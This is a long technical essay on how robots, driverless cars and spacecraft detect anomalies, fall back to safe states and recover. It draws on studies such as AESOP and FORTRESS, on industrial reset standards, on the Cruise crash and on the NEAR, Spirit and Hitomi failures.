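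### A fast alarm and a slow choice

Engineers can write a formula for the distance to a wall, but not for every reason why a drone shouldn't land on a particular roof. A large language model may recognise that a roof is on fire and suggest landing elsewhere, but it can take seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, dealt with the delay by splitting the work between two speeds. Their system, AESOP, works as follows:

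1. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful operation. If the scene is too unfamiliar, it raises the alarm.
2. The alarm starts a slower language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared fallbacks to use.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps every fallback on the list within reach. This usually makes the robot slow down.
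4. The robot then either resumes its task or commits to the chosen fallback.

For the third step, the planner computes a separate path to each fallback but requires all the paths to share the same first *K* commands, where *K* is large enough to cover the longest time the language model may take to answer. The robot can follow this shared stretch without knowing which fallback it will need. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if their model of the robot is correct and the answer arrives in time, the robot reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time after the alarm.

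Tests of the AESOP planner used 500 simulated scenarios in which a delivery drone could divert to a car park or a field. The language model had up to 1.5 seconds to respond. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

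The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the place the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. Sinha and colleagues tested the choice separately, on written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might encounter. They also timed the models' responses to queries from the drone's onboard computer. Both models in the table reasoned step by step before answering.

| Slow model | Dangerous anomalies recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous | Average answer time |
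|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 seconds |

Neither model met the simulation's 1.5-second limit, a figure taken from published timings of GPT-4 in ordinary conversation. GPT-4, the more accurate of the two, took over twelve times as long. The simulated drone averaged 2.5 metres per second in one flight, and at that speed it would travel 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. A drone can hover while it waits, but a car on a motorway has no equivalent way to wait.

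The guarantee also begins only when the fast detector raises the alarm, and if the detector misses an anomaly, the slow model never starts. In simulated driving scenes, with perfect lists of the objects in view, a small model that took 0.03 seconds flagged 69% of the anomalies, and a larger one that took 0.3 seconds flagged 95%. Both raised false alarms in 5% of normal scenes.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the whole system on a real drone in a few situations, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When another drone occupied the landing spot, theirs landed on a second spot, and when both spots were taken, it moved to a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. They left open what the robot should do if the model's answer doesn't arrive in time.

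### Two-speed designs since 2024

Newer models can still be slow. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, measured typical answer times of 1.7 to 22 seconds for nine vision-language models choosing a path for a pavement robot. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes that only checks that need little computation and are fixed beforehand must keep pace with the controller, while slower judgements can come later if the fast part of the system can tolerate the delay. Some learned checks are fast enough to keep pace. Liu and colleagues found that predicting the risk of each planned movement added 14 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about two centimetres.

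A robot can avoid waiting by doing the slow reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does this. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and another model lists dangers to avoid, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone needs 0.01 seconds to compare its surroundings with the list and 1.3 seconds to plan a path. In simulation, FORTRESS's fallback plans were safer and succeeded more often than those of a planner based on AESOP. That planner did not avoid such dangers on its way to the fallback.

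The stored answers can go out of date, for example if people walk onto a roof that was empty a minute ago. The accuracy of the fast comparison also depends heavily on which small model performs it. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy was 90% with one model but 73% and 66% with two others. Asking a slow reasoning model directly gave 64% to 87%.

In Peng and colleagues' system, a fast planner instead keeps proposing new paths and favours those that resemble the vision-language model's last choice, giving that choice less weight as it ages. In simulation, the robot's success rate stayed above 80% with delays of up to five seconds, whereas a robot that followed the old choice did much worse once the delay exceeded two seconds. If no valid answer arrives, the robot takes the path its own planner ranks highest. This fallback is reasonable when the model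 is used to choose between two pavements, but less so when it is used to judge whether the robot is in danger.

When there is danger, stopping is a better default, provided that stopping is safe. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a central server takes about 1.2 seconds to interpret the scene and issue safety-checked commands. Each command expires after a limited time. The server withholds a command if the vision-language model's output is malformed or if two robots' possible paths overlap, and the robots then hold their position.

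### What the guarantees depend on

#### A correct model of the robot

Kim and colleagues observe that methods for safe control are rigorous only when the robot moves as modelled. Jäger and colleagues showed how much this can matter in tests of a Simplex system they built for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They made the advanced controller steer the wrong way to see whether the fallback would keep the robot within that limit. The decision module predicted the robot's movement in steps of 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that matched the mathematical model exactly, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path.

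On the real robot, one step was far too few. The table covers nine set-ups, which combine three fallbacks with circular paths of three sizes.

| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation in each set-up | Set-ups that broke the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 5.4 to 11.4 metres | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.3 to 2.3 metres | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.6 to 1.1 metres | 2 of 9 |
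| 0.75 seconds | 0.4 to 0.7 metres | 0 of 9 |

The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Both failures with a half-second margin occurred when the robot could switch between two fallback controllers, an arrangement meant to give the advanced controller more freedom. The robot stayed within its limit with a margin of 0.75 seconds, which was found by trial and error. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the margin is enough for this robot on this ground. Wet pavement might require a larger margin.

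#### Limits on what people do

To check a stop against every possible movement of the people nearby, a planner must assume some limit on how they move. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) checks a car's fail-safe path against "worst-case occupancies", meaning all the places where other road users might be. As with the protective distance, the result depends on the assumed speed. The robot in the braking example takes 1.05 seconds to stop, and in that time a person can cover 1.7 metres at the earlier walking speed or 3.2 metres at the running speed.

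If the planner assumes that everyone walks, a runner can reach a place that the planner has verified as clear. If it assumes that anyone may start running in any direction, it may find no acceptable plan in a narrow aisle with a person in it, and the robot will stand still until the person leaves.

#### A fallback that doesn't fail too

Simplex tolerates errors in the advanced controller, but the fallback and the decision module have to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can crash them. A faulty sensor can also give all three parts wrong data. If the scanner reports clear floor where someone is standing, the advanced controller keeps driving and the decision module doesn't switch to the fallback.

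Even a small overlap between the causes of advanced-controller errors and fallback failures can make the two much more likely to happen together. Suppose, using invented rates, that the advanced controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails to correct one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in a million hours. If one error in 100 has a cause that also disables the fallback, both happen together about once in 90,000 hours.

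Running the fallback on a separate computer with its own power supply and sensors removes many causes of failure it would otherwise share with the main computer. If the brakes also need a constant signal from the fallback computer to stay released, as railway air brakes need constant air pressure, the robot stops when that computer crashes.

#### A rest state that suits the place

A robot can reach its fallback state exactly as planned and still be unsafe, for example if it has stopped on a railway crossing. The proof covers only how the robot gets to that state, so a person or a system has to judge whether the state itself is safe.

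Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether vision-language models could make that judgement for a small autonomous vessel. They used 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which of several short paths were acceptable and whether the vessel could stay where it was. Staying put was acceptable in only 45% of the scenes. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68%, after about 16 seconds. With so few scenes, the uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap.

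The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path away from it. They had particular trouble with small objects, and some mistook a diver's flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. In ten simulated fire scenes, the best model's choices on average took the vessel 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, but 0.3 metres closer in the first ten seconds.

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system on the water five times with a diver's flag. They raised the alarm by hand, and the model they used took about 30 seconds to choose a path. They recommend using a model that answers in under ten seconds by default, and a slower one only when there is time.

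## Recovery and the return to work

A robot in its rest state has stopped endangering people, but it has also stopped working. People often call everything between that moment and the next delivery "recovery", although a robot can succeed at one part of it and fail at another. Gao and colleagues separate three outcomes:

- safe-state recovery removes the immediate danger;
- task recovery restores the conditions for reaching the goal;
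- task resumption means that the robot carries on with the task.

Completing one stage of recovery doesn't guarantee the next. When the warehouse robot halted two metres from the electrician, it achieved safe-state recovery in about a second and a half. But suppose the braking tilted the bin in its gripper. After the electrician walks away, the robot still can't deliver the bin, because it is about to slip. For task recovery, the robot has to set the bin down and grip it again. Even then, it may have no delivery to resume, because the control room may have sent another robot with a replacement.

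Moving the arm back to where it was before the anomaly wouldn't help, because that wouldn't restore the bin. Restarting the software has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues point out that a restarted robot can reload its plan and its last estimate of where things were, but it needs fresh observations before relying on either, because someone may have moved the bin or pushed the robot in the meantime. The robot also has to discard old commands. If movements that a learned policy planned before the stop are still queued when the stop ends, the robot will act on an outdated view of the scene.

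*CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant with a recovery skill for interrupted tasks. The skill fails if the robot can't find the object or its destination, can't get a grip, can't complete a required movement, or fails a second check that it is still holding the object. Passing that check only allows the task to continue. A separate component still monitors whether the robot has completed the task.

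### The door-handle experiment

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a simple recovery routine helps a learned policy. The policy was trained in simulation to make a robot arm on a table reach for a door handle, guided by a camera on its wrist. On the real door, with nobody interfering, it succeeded in 16 of 25 runs (64%).

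To build an anomaly detector, the researchers collected 3,700 images from the wrist camera during normal work. A neural network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. While the arm moves, the detector compares each new image's numbers with those of the stored images and raises an alarm if the distance to the closest match exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using another 692 images, a fifth of which showed anomalies such as a hand in the way, an object covering the handle or an arm that had gone off course.

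After an alarm, the robot tries three strategies in order, moving to the next only if the anomaly persists:

1. **Pause.** The arm waits for 4 to 5 seconds in case the obstruction goes away.
2. **Nudge.** The arm shifts by a couple of centimetres at random. The policy may succeed from the new position, and the new view may also clear a false alarm.
3. **Restart.** The arm moves to a new starting position and begins the task again. The robot picks this position using a statistical model of 45 starts from which the policy had succeeded.

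Recovery time counts towards the maximum length of a run, so the robot can't repeat the sequence for ever. The paper's abstract calls the restart position a "safe state". The evidence for this is that the task has worked from similar positions, which makes it a good place to try again but not necessarily a rest state.

Santhanam and colleagues tested the arm with and without anomaly detection and recovery, running 20 trials of each version and deliberately introducing anomalies. The arm succeeded in 15 trials (75%) with detection and recovery and in none without them.

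| Strategy | Times tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 |
| Nudge | 45 | 3 |
| Restart | 42 | 9 |

False alarms set off some of these recoveries, often because the arm's own movement had blurred the image. Santhanam and colleagues don't report how many, but in a separate test the detector flagged 79 of 96 anomalous images and 28 of 371 normal ones. At the detector's speed of 15 images a second, that would mean about one false alarm per second of normal work if the errors were evenly spread. They probably weren't, since blur tends to affect several images in a row.

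The pauses alone added 10 to 12 seconds to the average trial. A false alarm can also make the robot restart and abandon an attempt that may have been going well.

Missed anomalies did more harm. Most of the five failed trials ended with the arm hitting the handle after the detector did not raise an alarm. The robot also uses this detector to check whether an anomaly has gone away, so a miss can end a recovery too early.

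### What so small a test can show

The difference between 0 and 15 successes is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all 15 successes would go to the version with recovery would be less than one in two million. The size of the benefit is less certain. With 15 successes in 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. A version that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

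These figures apply only to the anomalies tested, which the experimenters chose and which resembled the ones they had used to set the threshold. The 0% result shows that the disturbances were strong enough to make the unaided policy fail every time, but not how often such disturbances occur. If they affected one run in 100 (an invented rate) and recovery made no difference to the other 99, the overall success rate would rise only from 63.4% to 64.1%.

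The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the detector. Only the version with recovery could start again from a favourable position. A robot that restarted whenever a run took too long might have achieved some of the same improvement.

A second experiment gave a much weaker result. A different arm, controlled by the general-purpose policy Octo, had to put an apple-like object in a bowl. In 25 runs per condition, it succeeded 56% of the time when undisturbed, 48% with anomalies, and 60% with anomalies and recovery. When there were anomalies, the arm succeeded in only three more runs with recovery than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

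Restarting was again the most successful strategy, but its place in the sequence may have helped. The experimenters removed each anomaly after 5 to 8 seconds. If the pause was as long as in the door-handle task, it would often have ended just before the obstruction disappeared, and the restart would have come just after. On the other hand, the restart had to handle the cases that the other two strategies had failed to resolve. Santhanam and colleagues recommend testing each strategy separately.

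*Imagining Recovery* (2026) reports a larger test on a real arm, which also counted dangerous outcomes. Its system, CoRe, simulates possible movements in a predictive model, moves the arm to a position from which the policy can rejoin the task, takes new camera images and continues. Of 100 runs without CoRe, 21 ended in a collision or an emergency stop. With CoRe, 5 of 100 did, and in one of those the experimenters' push drove the arm into clutter before recovery could begin. This is better evidence that recovery can reduce danger as well as save the task. However, planning took a median of 9.7 seconds and movement a median of 8.8 seconds.

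### Who may end a stop

In both experiments, a program decided when the arm could continue. Factories have stricter rules for safety functions, because a person may be within reach when the machine starts again. Under the clause of ISO 13849-1 headed *Manual reset function*, a stop triggered by a safeguard must stay in force until conditions are safe for a restart. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person then has to confirm the end of the stop with a separate, deliberate action. The reset control for this must

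- be a separate device that a person operates by hand;
- work only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working;
- never start a movement or create a hazard itself, but only allow the controller to accept a separate start command;
- take effect when the person releases it.

Restarting the machine takes two actions, a reset and a start. If the reset button also started the motors, a worker who only wanted to clear an alarm could set the arm moving towards a colleague. The reset takes effect only when the worker releases the button, so a button that is jammed or taped down can't keep resetting the machine.

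Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* explains that ISO 13849 puts the button outside the guarded area, and Omron's *Let’s Get Practical* quotes a recommendation that start and reset controls be placed where there is a clear view of that area. Otherwise, one worker could restart the machine without seeing another who had gone in to straighten a part.

Both rules assume an area with a boundary, which the warehouse robot doesn't have. A remote operator may also see only what the robot's cameras show. Those cameras could miss an electrician who has stepped behind a rack, so an empty image is poor evidence that the aisle is clear. Someone on site could walk down the aisle before releasing the robot, or the operator could check fixed cameras that cover the space behind the racks.

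A robot can end some stops without human help. Gao and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lets a robot resume automatically, under defined conditions, after a monitored stop for someone in its workspace. The cause of such a stop is known, and the sensors that detected the person can also check that the person has left.

Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures* tells customers that a program must never acknowledge and reset a robot stop automatically. After a collision, someone has to remove the obstacle and make sure the operators are out of the way. If there was no collision, the arm is working too close to its limits, and someone should adjust the program, for example by reducing the acceleration. According to Universal Robots, an application that stops every day is badly designed, and automatic resets hide faults until they cause a failure.

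*Robot Collision Recovery and Prevention*, an article on the trade site Control.com, calls collisions the best candidates for automated recovery. After a collision, the controller can run a routine that moves the robot back along its path or to a known position. If the robot has entered a forbidden zone, however, a technician has to clear the fault and move the robot out by hand.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the robot may back away by itself but has to wait for a person before it resumes work. A sensible rule for the warehouse robot would let it resume automatically only when it can verify that the cause of the stop is gone. It could verify this when a person has left an aisle that its sensors cover completely, but not when an unidentified object is caught under its chassis.

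### Recovering with fewer protections

ABB's arms combine an automatic retreat with a wait for a person. ABB's *Collision Detection* (2010) describes an arm that stops when it detects abnormal torque and then backs away to relieve the pressure. *Overview of robot stopping functions*, part of an ABB manual, gives the full sequence:

1. The controller cuts the power to the motors and applies the brakes.
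2. Once the arm is still, the controller reconnects the power and moves the arm a short distance back along its path.
3. The program halts with an error message, and the motors stay on.
4. After someone acknowledges the message, the program can resume.

*Running in production*, from the manual for a newer ABB controller, describes the same retreat and halt. The retreat can matter a great deal to a person pinned by the arm. But ABB markets the function as protection for equipment and workpieces, and a programmer can switch it off, so nobody should rely on it to free a trapped worker.

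According to *System parameters*, also from an ABB manual, engineers can set the retreat to cover up to half a second of the preceding movement, so an arm that was moving fast backs off farther. With a setting of 0.1 seconds, an arm that had been moving at 1 metre per second would retreat by roughly 10 centimetres. The default for one model, the IRB 14000, is zero, so by default that arm doesn't back off, and some force may remain after the collision. Backing off can also be dangerous, since the path behind the arm may no longer be clear.

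A monitor that stops a robot arm whenever it is outside its permitted area will also stop it on its way back in. Manufacturers solve this by suspending some of the monitoring while a person moves the arm.

Hyundai Robotics' *Recovery mode* describes how to recover a robot after a safety stop. The operator switches to manual mode and presses "Status Recovery", which temporarily disables position detection so that they can adjust the arm's angle and position without triggering the safety functions. Pressing the button again ends recovery mode, and the operator must then recheck the safety layout and the positions stored in the program. Doosan Robotics' *Recovery Motion* warns that the company's recovery mode doesn't check for position violations either, so an operator can drive a joint as far as its hardware limit.

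ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes a more limited suspension. The operator switches to manual mode and steers the arm back while holding an enabling device, a switch that stops the arm when released. Manual mode mutes stops from the supervision functions, and the checks on tool force and payload are inactive, but the controller normally limits the tool, wrist and elbow to 250 millimetres per second. If the arm returns to a permitted position and then leaves it again, it stops, and the operator must release the device to confirm the new violation before continuing. Mecademic's small robots also move much more slowly in recovery mode.

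The speed limit gives the operator time to react. In half a second, an arm at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres, compared with 50 centimetres at 1 metre per second. But the operator has to notice whatever the suspended functions would have detected. Recovery therefore removes some of the automatic protection when people are likely to be close to the robot, as the three men killed between 1979 and 1984 were.

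### How a car leaves a minimal risk condition

Driverless cars have detailed rules for coming to a stop but few for what happens next. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, reviewed regulations and standards for privately owned cars that can drive themselves on certain roads. They found that most research and regulation covers only the steps up to the car's minimal risk condition.

The rules that do exist differ:

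- Under EU rules, the car may leave its stopped state only after its own self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.
- ISO 23793-1, a standard on these stopping manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the car resumes.
- German and Swiss rules have a remote operator check the manoeuvre that the car proposes, or choose among several. In Germany the operator must also suggest an alternative if the car asks for one.
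- In Switzerland, if the car can't get away by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

None of these rules covers how to proceed if the cause can't be removed and the car has to leave the road, or what to do about a partial failure that leaves the car able to drive, such as the loss of a backup power supply. The EU leaves operating instructions to the manufacturer's manual.

Applying the EU condition strictly could even be dangerous. If a car stopped on trolley tracks, as the Waymo taxi did in San Diego, waiting for someone to confirm that the cause of the stop was gone might keep it there until a train came.

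#### Why the car stopped

Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 reasons for a stop into three groups, because how the car should leave the stop depends on why it stopped.

| Reason for the stop | Examples | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A failure or a change on a road where the car is meant to cope | Broken sensor, lost radio link, flash ice, objects on the road | Has the problem gone, and if not, can the car still move safely? |
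| The car reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for | Unreliable sensor data, misleading signs, a driver who didn't take over | Are conditions within the limits again, and will they stay there? |
| The designers did not allow for the event | A hazard worse than they assumed, misbehaving passengers | Can the car continue, and could the same thing happen again at once? |

The remote operator has to answer these questions before releasing the car. The operator must understand the situation inside and outside the car, talk to the passengers if necessary, and make sure that the cause of the problem is gone or that the car can drive with what still works. The operator may have to plan another manoeuvre, or switch off the automated system and take control. Afterwards, the operator monitors the car and hands control back.

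Much of the operator's information comes from the car itself, which may have stopped because its sensors or radio link failed. An operator who looks after several cars may also have to switch suddenly from long, monotonous monitoring to an urgent decision. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely but expect them to become rarer with experience.

#### Stay, limp or drive on

The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities. There is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. On the hard shoulder, the operator may leave even a working car where it is, because rejoining fast traffic could be more dangerous than waiting. On urban and rural roads, the difference in speed is smaller, so there is usually more time to decide.

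Moving the car has its own risks. The connection could fail halfway and leave the car in a worse place, or a damaged car could swerve into the next lane. Other drivers may also have grown used to the stationary car and be surprised when it moves.

Whether a car stopped in a motorway lane should wait for help or move can depend on how soon help will arrive. In the earlier example, the car's collision risk in the lane was 1.5% per hour. Suppose that limping to the shoulder carries a 0.5% risk of a collision, the same as waiting in the lane for 20 minutes. The car should then stay if a recovery crew can close the lane within ten minutes, but move if the crew needs an hour. This assumes that the collisions would be equally severe and that the shoulder is safe. A real operator would also have to estimate the risks without knowing exactly what is wrong with the car.

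Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons an automated car might stop, using yes-or-no questions to trace what could happen next. They did this in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. This method can reveal gaps in the rules, but it doesn't provide estimates of how often each outcome would occur. In most cases, the car could stop safely. Many of the sequences then ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. In a few cases, the car would have kept driving when traffic rules or its own design limits required it to stop.

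They suggest that better self-checks and more backup systems could take over some of the operator's work, but they expect the cars to still need outside help while they are being introduced. They also discuss keeping cars off roads where the cars could not stop acceptably, as in the earlier bridge example.

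## When recovery causes a new anomaly

When a robot tries to recover, something is already wrong with it, and the recovery can do more harm than the original anomaly. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

### The Cruise crash

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her there, and the impact threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

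| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper strikes her, but the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
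| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Leaving the lane might have been reasonable if another vehicle had only bumped the car from the side, but with a person underneath, it needed to stay where it was. The software had braked for an unclassified object in case it was a vulnerable road user, but this precaution did not keep the car from moving again. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so a self-test would probably not have kept the car in place.

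A second anomaly ended the recovery. The wheel's rotation didn't match the car's movement, which triggered the degraded mode. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never identified that someone was under the car, although her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. It briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. As with the object caught under the warehouse robot, the mismatch was enough to justify stopping, whatever the cause.

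The car was still slow to respond. It entered the degraded mode two seconds after the wheel spin and took another three to stop. The investigators' report calls this response an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that the mode slows the car gradually. He also warns that the reports are heavily redacted and recommends assuming that they present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

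### Three spacecraft

A spacecraft's automatic recovery has to work with no one nearby to press a stop button. When it goes wrong, official investigators often publish more detail about the software than a robot maker would.

#### NEAR and the aborted burn

On 20 December 1998, the American spacecraft NEAR fired its main engine to begin its approach to the asteroid Eros. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes, but the computer aborted it within a fraction of a second. The official review, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), traced the abort to a false alarm. The engine's normal jolt on starting exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low.

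The spacecraft then ran a prepared list of commands for an aborted burn. The list lacked the command to return steering from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel. From surviving data and simulations, the board reconstructed what happened next:

1. The thrusters swung the craft towards the Sun at about 1 degree per second.
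2. The command list cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over but couldn't stop the turn in time, so the craft overshot the Sun.
3. The computer started a momentum dump, in which the thrusters fire to remove excess rotation.
4. When the dump ended, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds. The steering software used them to turn the craft back towards the Sun, which added rotation and set off another dump.

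An onboard rule allowed 300 seconds for each dump. If a dump took longer, the rule switched to the other of two steering computers in case the first was faulty. After five switches, a built-in limit disabled the rule, which ended both the switching and the time limit on the dumps. The craft carried out eight more dumps over the next seven hours, one lasting more than 1,000 seconds, and probably lost most of the wasted fuel then. In all, it carried out 15 dumps and used 29 kg of fuel.

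The board could not fully explain why the dumps continued. The first switch of computers should have corrected the steering, and in the simulations the craft recovered soon afterwards unless the investigators added another fault. They came closest to the real events when they made the simulated gyroscopes 7 to 10 times noisier than measured. They also found 17 software errors, but these did not explain the whole episode either.

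NEAR was silent for 27 hours and eventually settled into its lowest safe mode, facing the Sun. *NEAR Mission Design*, by Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar, reports that a second attempt at the burn succeeded two weeks later and that the craft entered orbit around Eros in February 2000. It arrived 13 months later than planned, with little or no spare fuel.

#### Spirit and the repeated restarts

NASA's rover Spirit had been on Mars for less than three weeks when it stopped sending usable data on 21 January 2004. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, explain that the rover stored files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and held an index of them in working memory. The index kept entries for deleted files, so it grew until no working memory was left. A program then stalled while trying to create a file, and a health monitor restarted the computer.

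Restarting cleared Spirit's working memory, but the software immediately rebuilt the same index from flash memory and ran out of space again. The rover waited 15 minutes before the first repeat restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. It also alternated between copies of the flight software, which did not help because the copies used the same files. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reports more than 130 restarts in total.

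The stalled program also held a lock on the file system. The shutdown routine needed that lock and waited for it indefinitely, so Spirit stayed awake at night and drained its batteries. When the charge ran low, the software tried to shut down, which failed for the same reason. Circuits in the battery charger finally disconnected the batteries.

After sunlight woke Spirit, engineers regained control with a command that the hardware could process by itself. The command made the software start without the flash files, in what the engineers called "crippled mode". The rover returned to normal scientific work 12 Martian days later.

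#### Hitomi and the thruster settings

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The satellite cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an investigation by the Japanese space agency JAXA, describes two separate errors.

The first concerned the satellite's rotation. Gyroscopes measure rotation with a small error, called the bias, which the computer estimates with the help of a star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's orientation from the stars. The computer then calculates

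estimated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

After Hitomi turned towards a new target, the star tracker stopped supplying data while the gyroscope's bias estimate was temporarily high, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was still, so the gyroscope reading was close to zero, but subtracting the bias estimate gave a rotation of about −21.7 degrees per hour. To correct this nonexistent rotation, the reaction wheels turned the satellite at about 22 degrees per hour in the opposite direction.

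The star tracker later supplied the right orientation, but the computer rejected this reading because it differed from the computer's own estimate by more than one degree. A Sun sensor could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun, but the software did not use it to check. Hitomi kept rotating for about six hours, until the wheels could absorb no more momentum. It then switched to its safe hold, in which thrusters stop any spin and point the satellite at the Sun.

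The second error was in the thruster settings. Four weeks earlier, an operator had entered new settings by hand and left minus signs on numbers that should have been positive. Nobody ran the result through the simulator. In a simplified example from JAXA, a turn in one direction requires thrusters 2 and 4 to fire for 100 seconds:

| Step | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
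| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firing times with the wrong signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After a fuel-saving step subtracts the lowest number from all four | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 push the satellite the other way, so a command to slow the spin made it faster. JAXA estimated from simulations that the solar panels would break off at around 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times as fast as the rotation that had led to the safe hold. JAXA had no data from the last half hour, so it inferred this stage from simulations and observations of the debris.

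### Why these recoveries failed

One cause was that recovery relied on the same wrong information as the original response. Cruise's car pulled over because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, Hitomi's wheels responded to the wrong bias estimate, and each of Spirit's restarts read the same files. Hitomi's safe hold did better because it switched to a backup computer and backup sensors, but it then used settings that nobody had checked.

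Recovery also gets less testing than normal work. NEAR's operators had simulated the burn but not an aborted burn. When investigators later simulated the abort, every run showed the damage done by the missing command, which had been in an earlier version of the list. Spirit's team had run long rehearsals, but the rehearsals never produced as many files as the rover accumulated on its journey and on Mars.

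Normal use doesn't make up for this lack of testing. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 deliveries, needs recovery in 50 of them, and needs a second kind of recovery in five of those 50. It then uses its normal software 200 times as often as the first recovery routine and 2,000 times as often as the second. An error in the second routine could go unnoticed for years, and when it appears, two other things will already have gone wrong.

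Recovery can also create the conditions that trigger it again. NEAR's first dump led directly to the second, and Spirit's restarts rebuilt the index that had caused them. Such a loop can use up the power or fuel the machine needs to wait safely. Spirit drained its batteries. NEAR lost fuel, then ran so low on power that its data recorder switched off and lost its contents, which is one reason the board could not explain everything that happened.

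### The case for escalation

The cases support a simple rule. If recovery fails, or a new anomaly appears while it is under way, the machine should move to a more restrictive state without waiting for a diagnosis. The argument has four premises:

1. A failed recovery or a new anomaly is evidence that the machine has wrong information or is using an unsuitable remedy.
2. Another action based on the same information is therefore less likely to work and more likely to do harm.
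3. The machine can reach a more restrictive state that depends on less information and fewer working parts.
4. Waiting in that state does less harm than further action might.

The first premise may not hold if the new alarm is false. In the earlier warehouse example, two alarms in three were false because so few tasks failed, but recoveries fail much more often. If one recovery in four fails, about 97% of the same monitor's alarms during recovery are true. The unusual movements during recovery might cause more false alarms, but even if the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%, about three alarms in four would still be true. A robot therefore has more reason to act on an alarm during recovery than during normal work.

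The second premise is a matter of probability, and a short calculation can show how quickly another attempt becomes less likely to succeed. The type of attempt also matters, because driving off after a collision can hurt someone, while looking again at an aisle is very unlikely to.

The third premise failed on the Hitomi satellite, whose safe hold was meant to be more secure than normal operation but depended on thrusters with untested settings. The satellite escalated to safe hold as designed and destroyed itself. Each step of escalation therefore has to rely on fewer and better-tested parts than the one before. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar recommendation for safe modes, having found NEAR's "overly complex".

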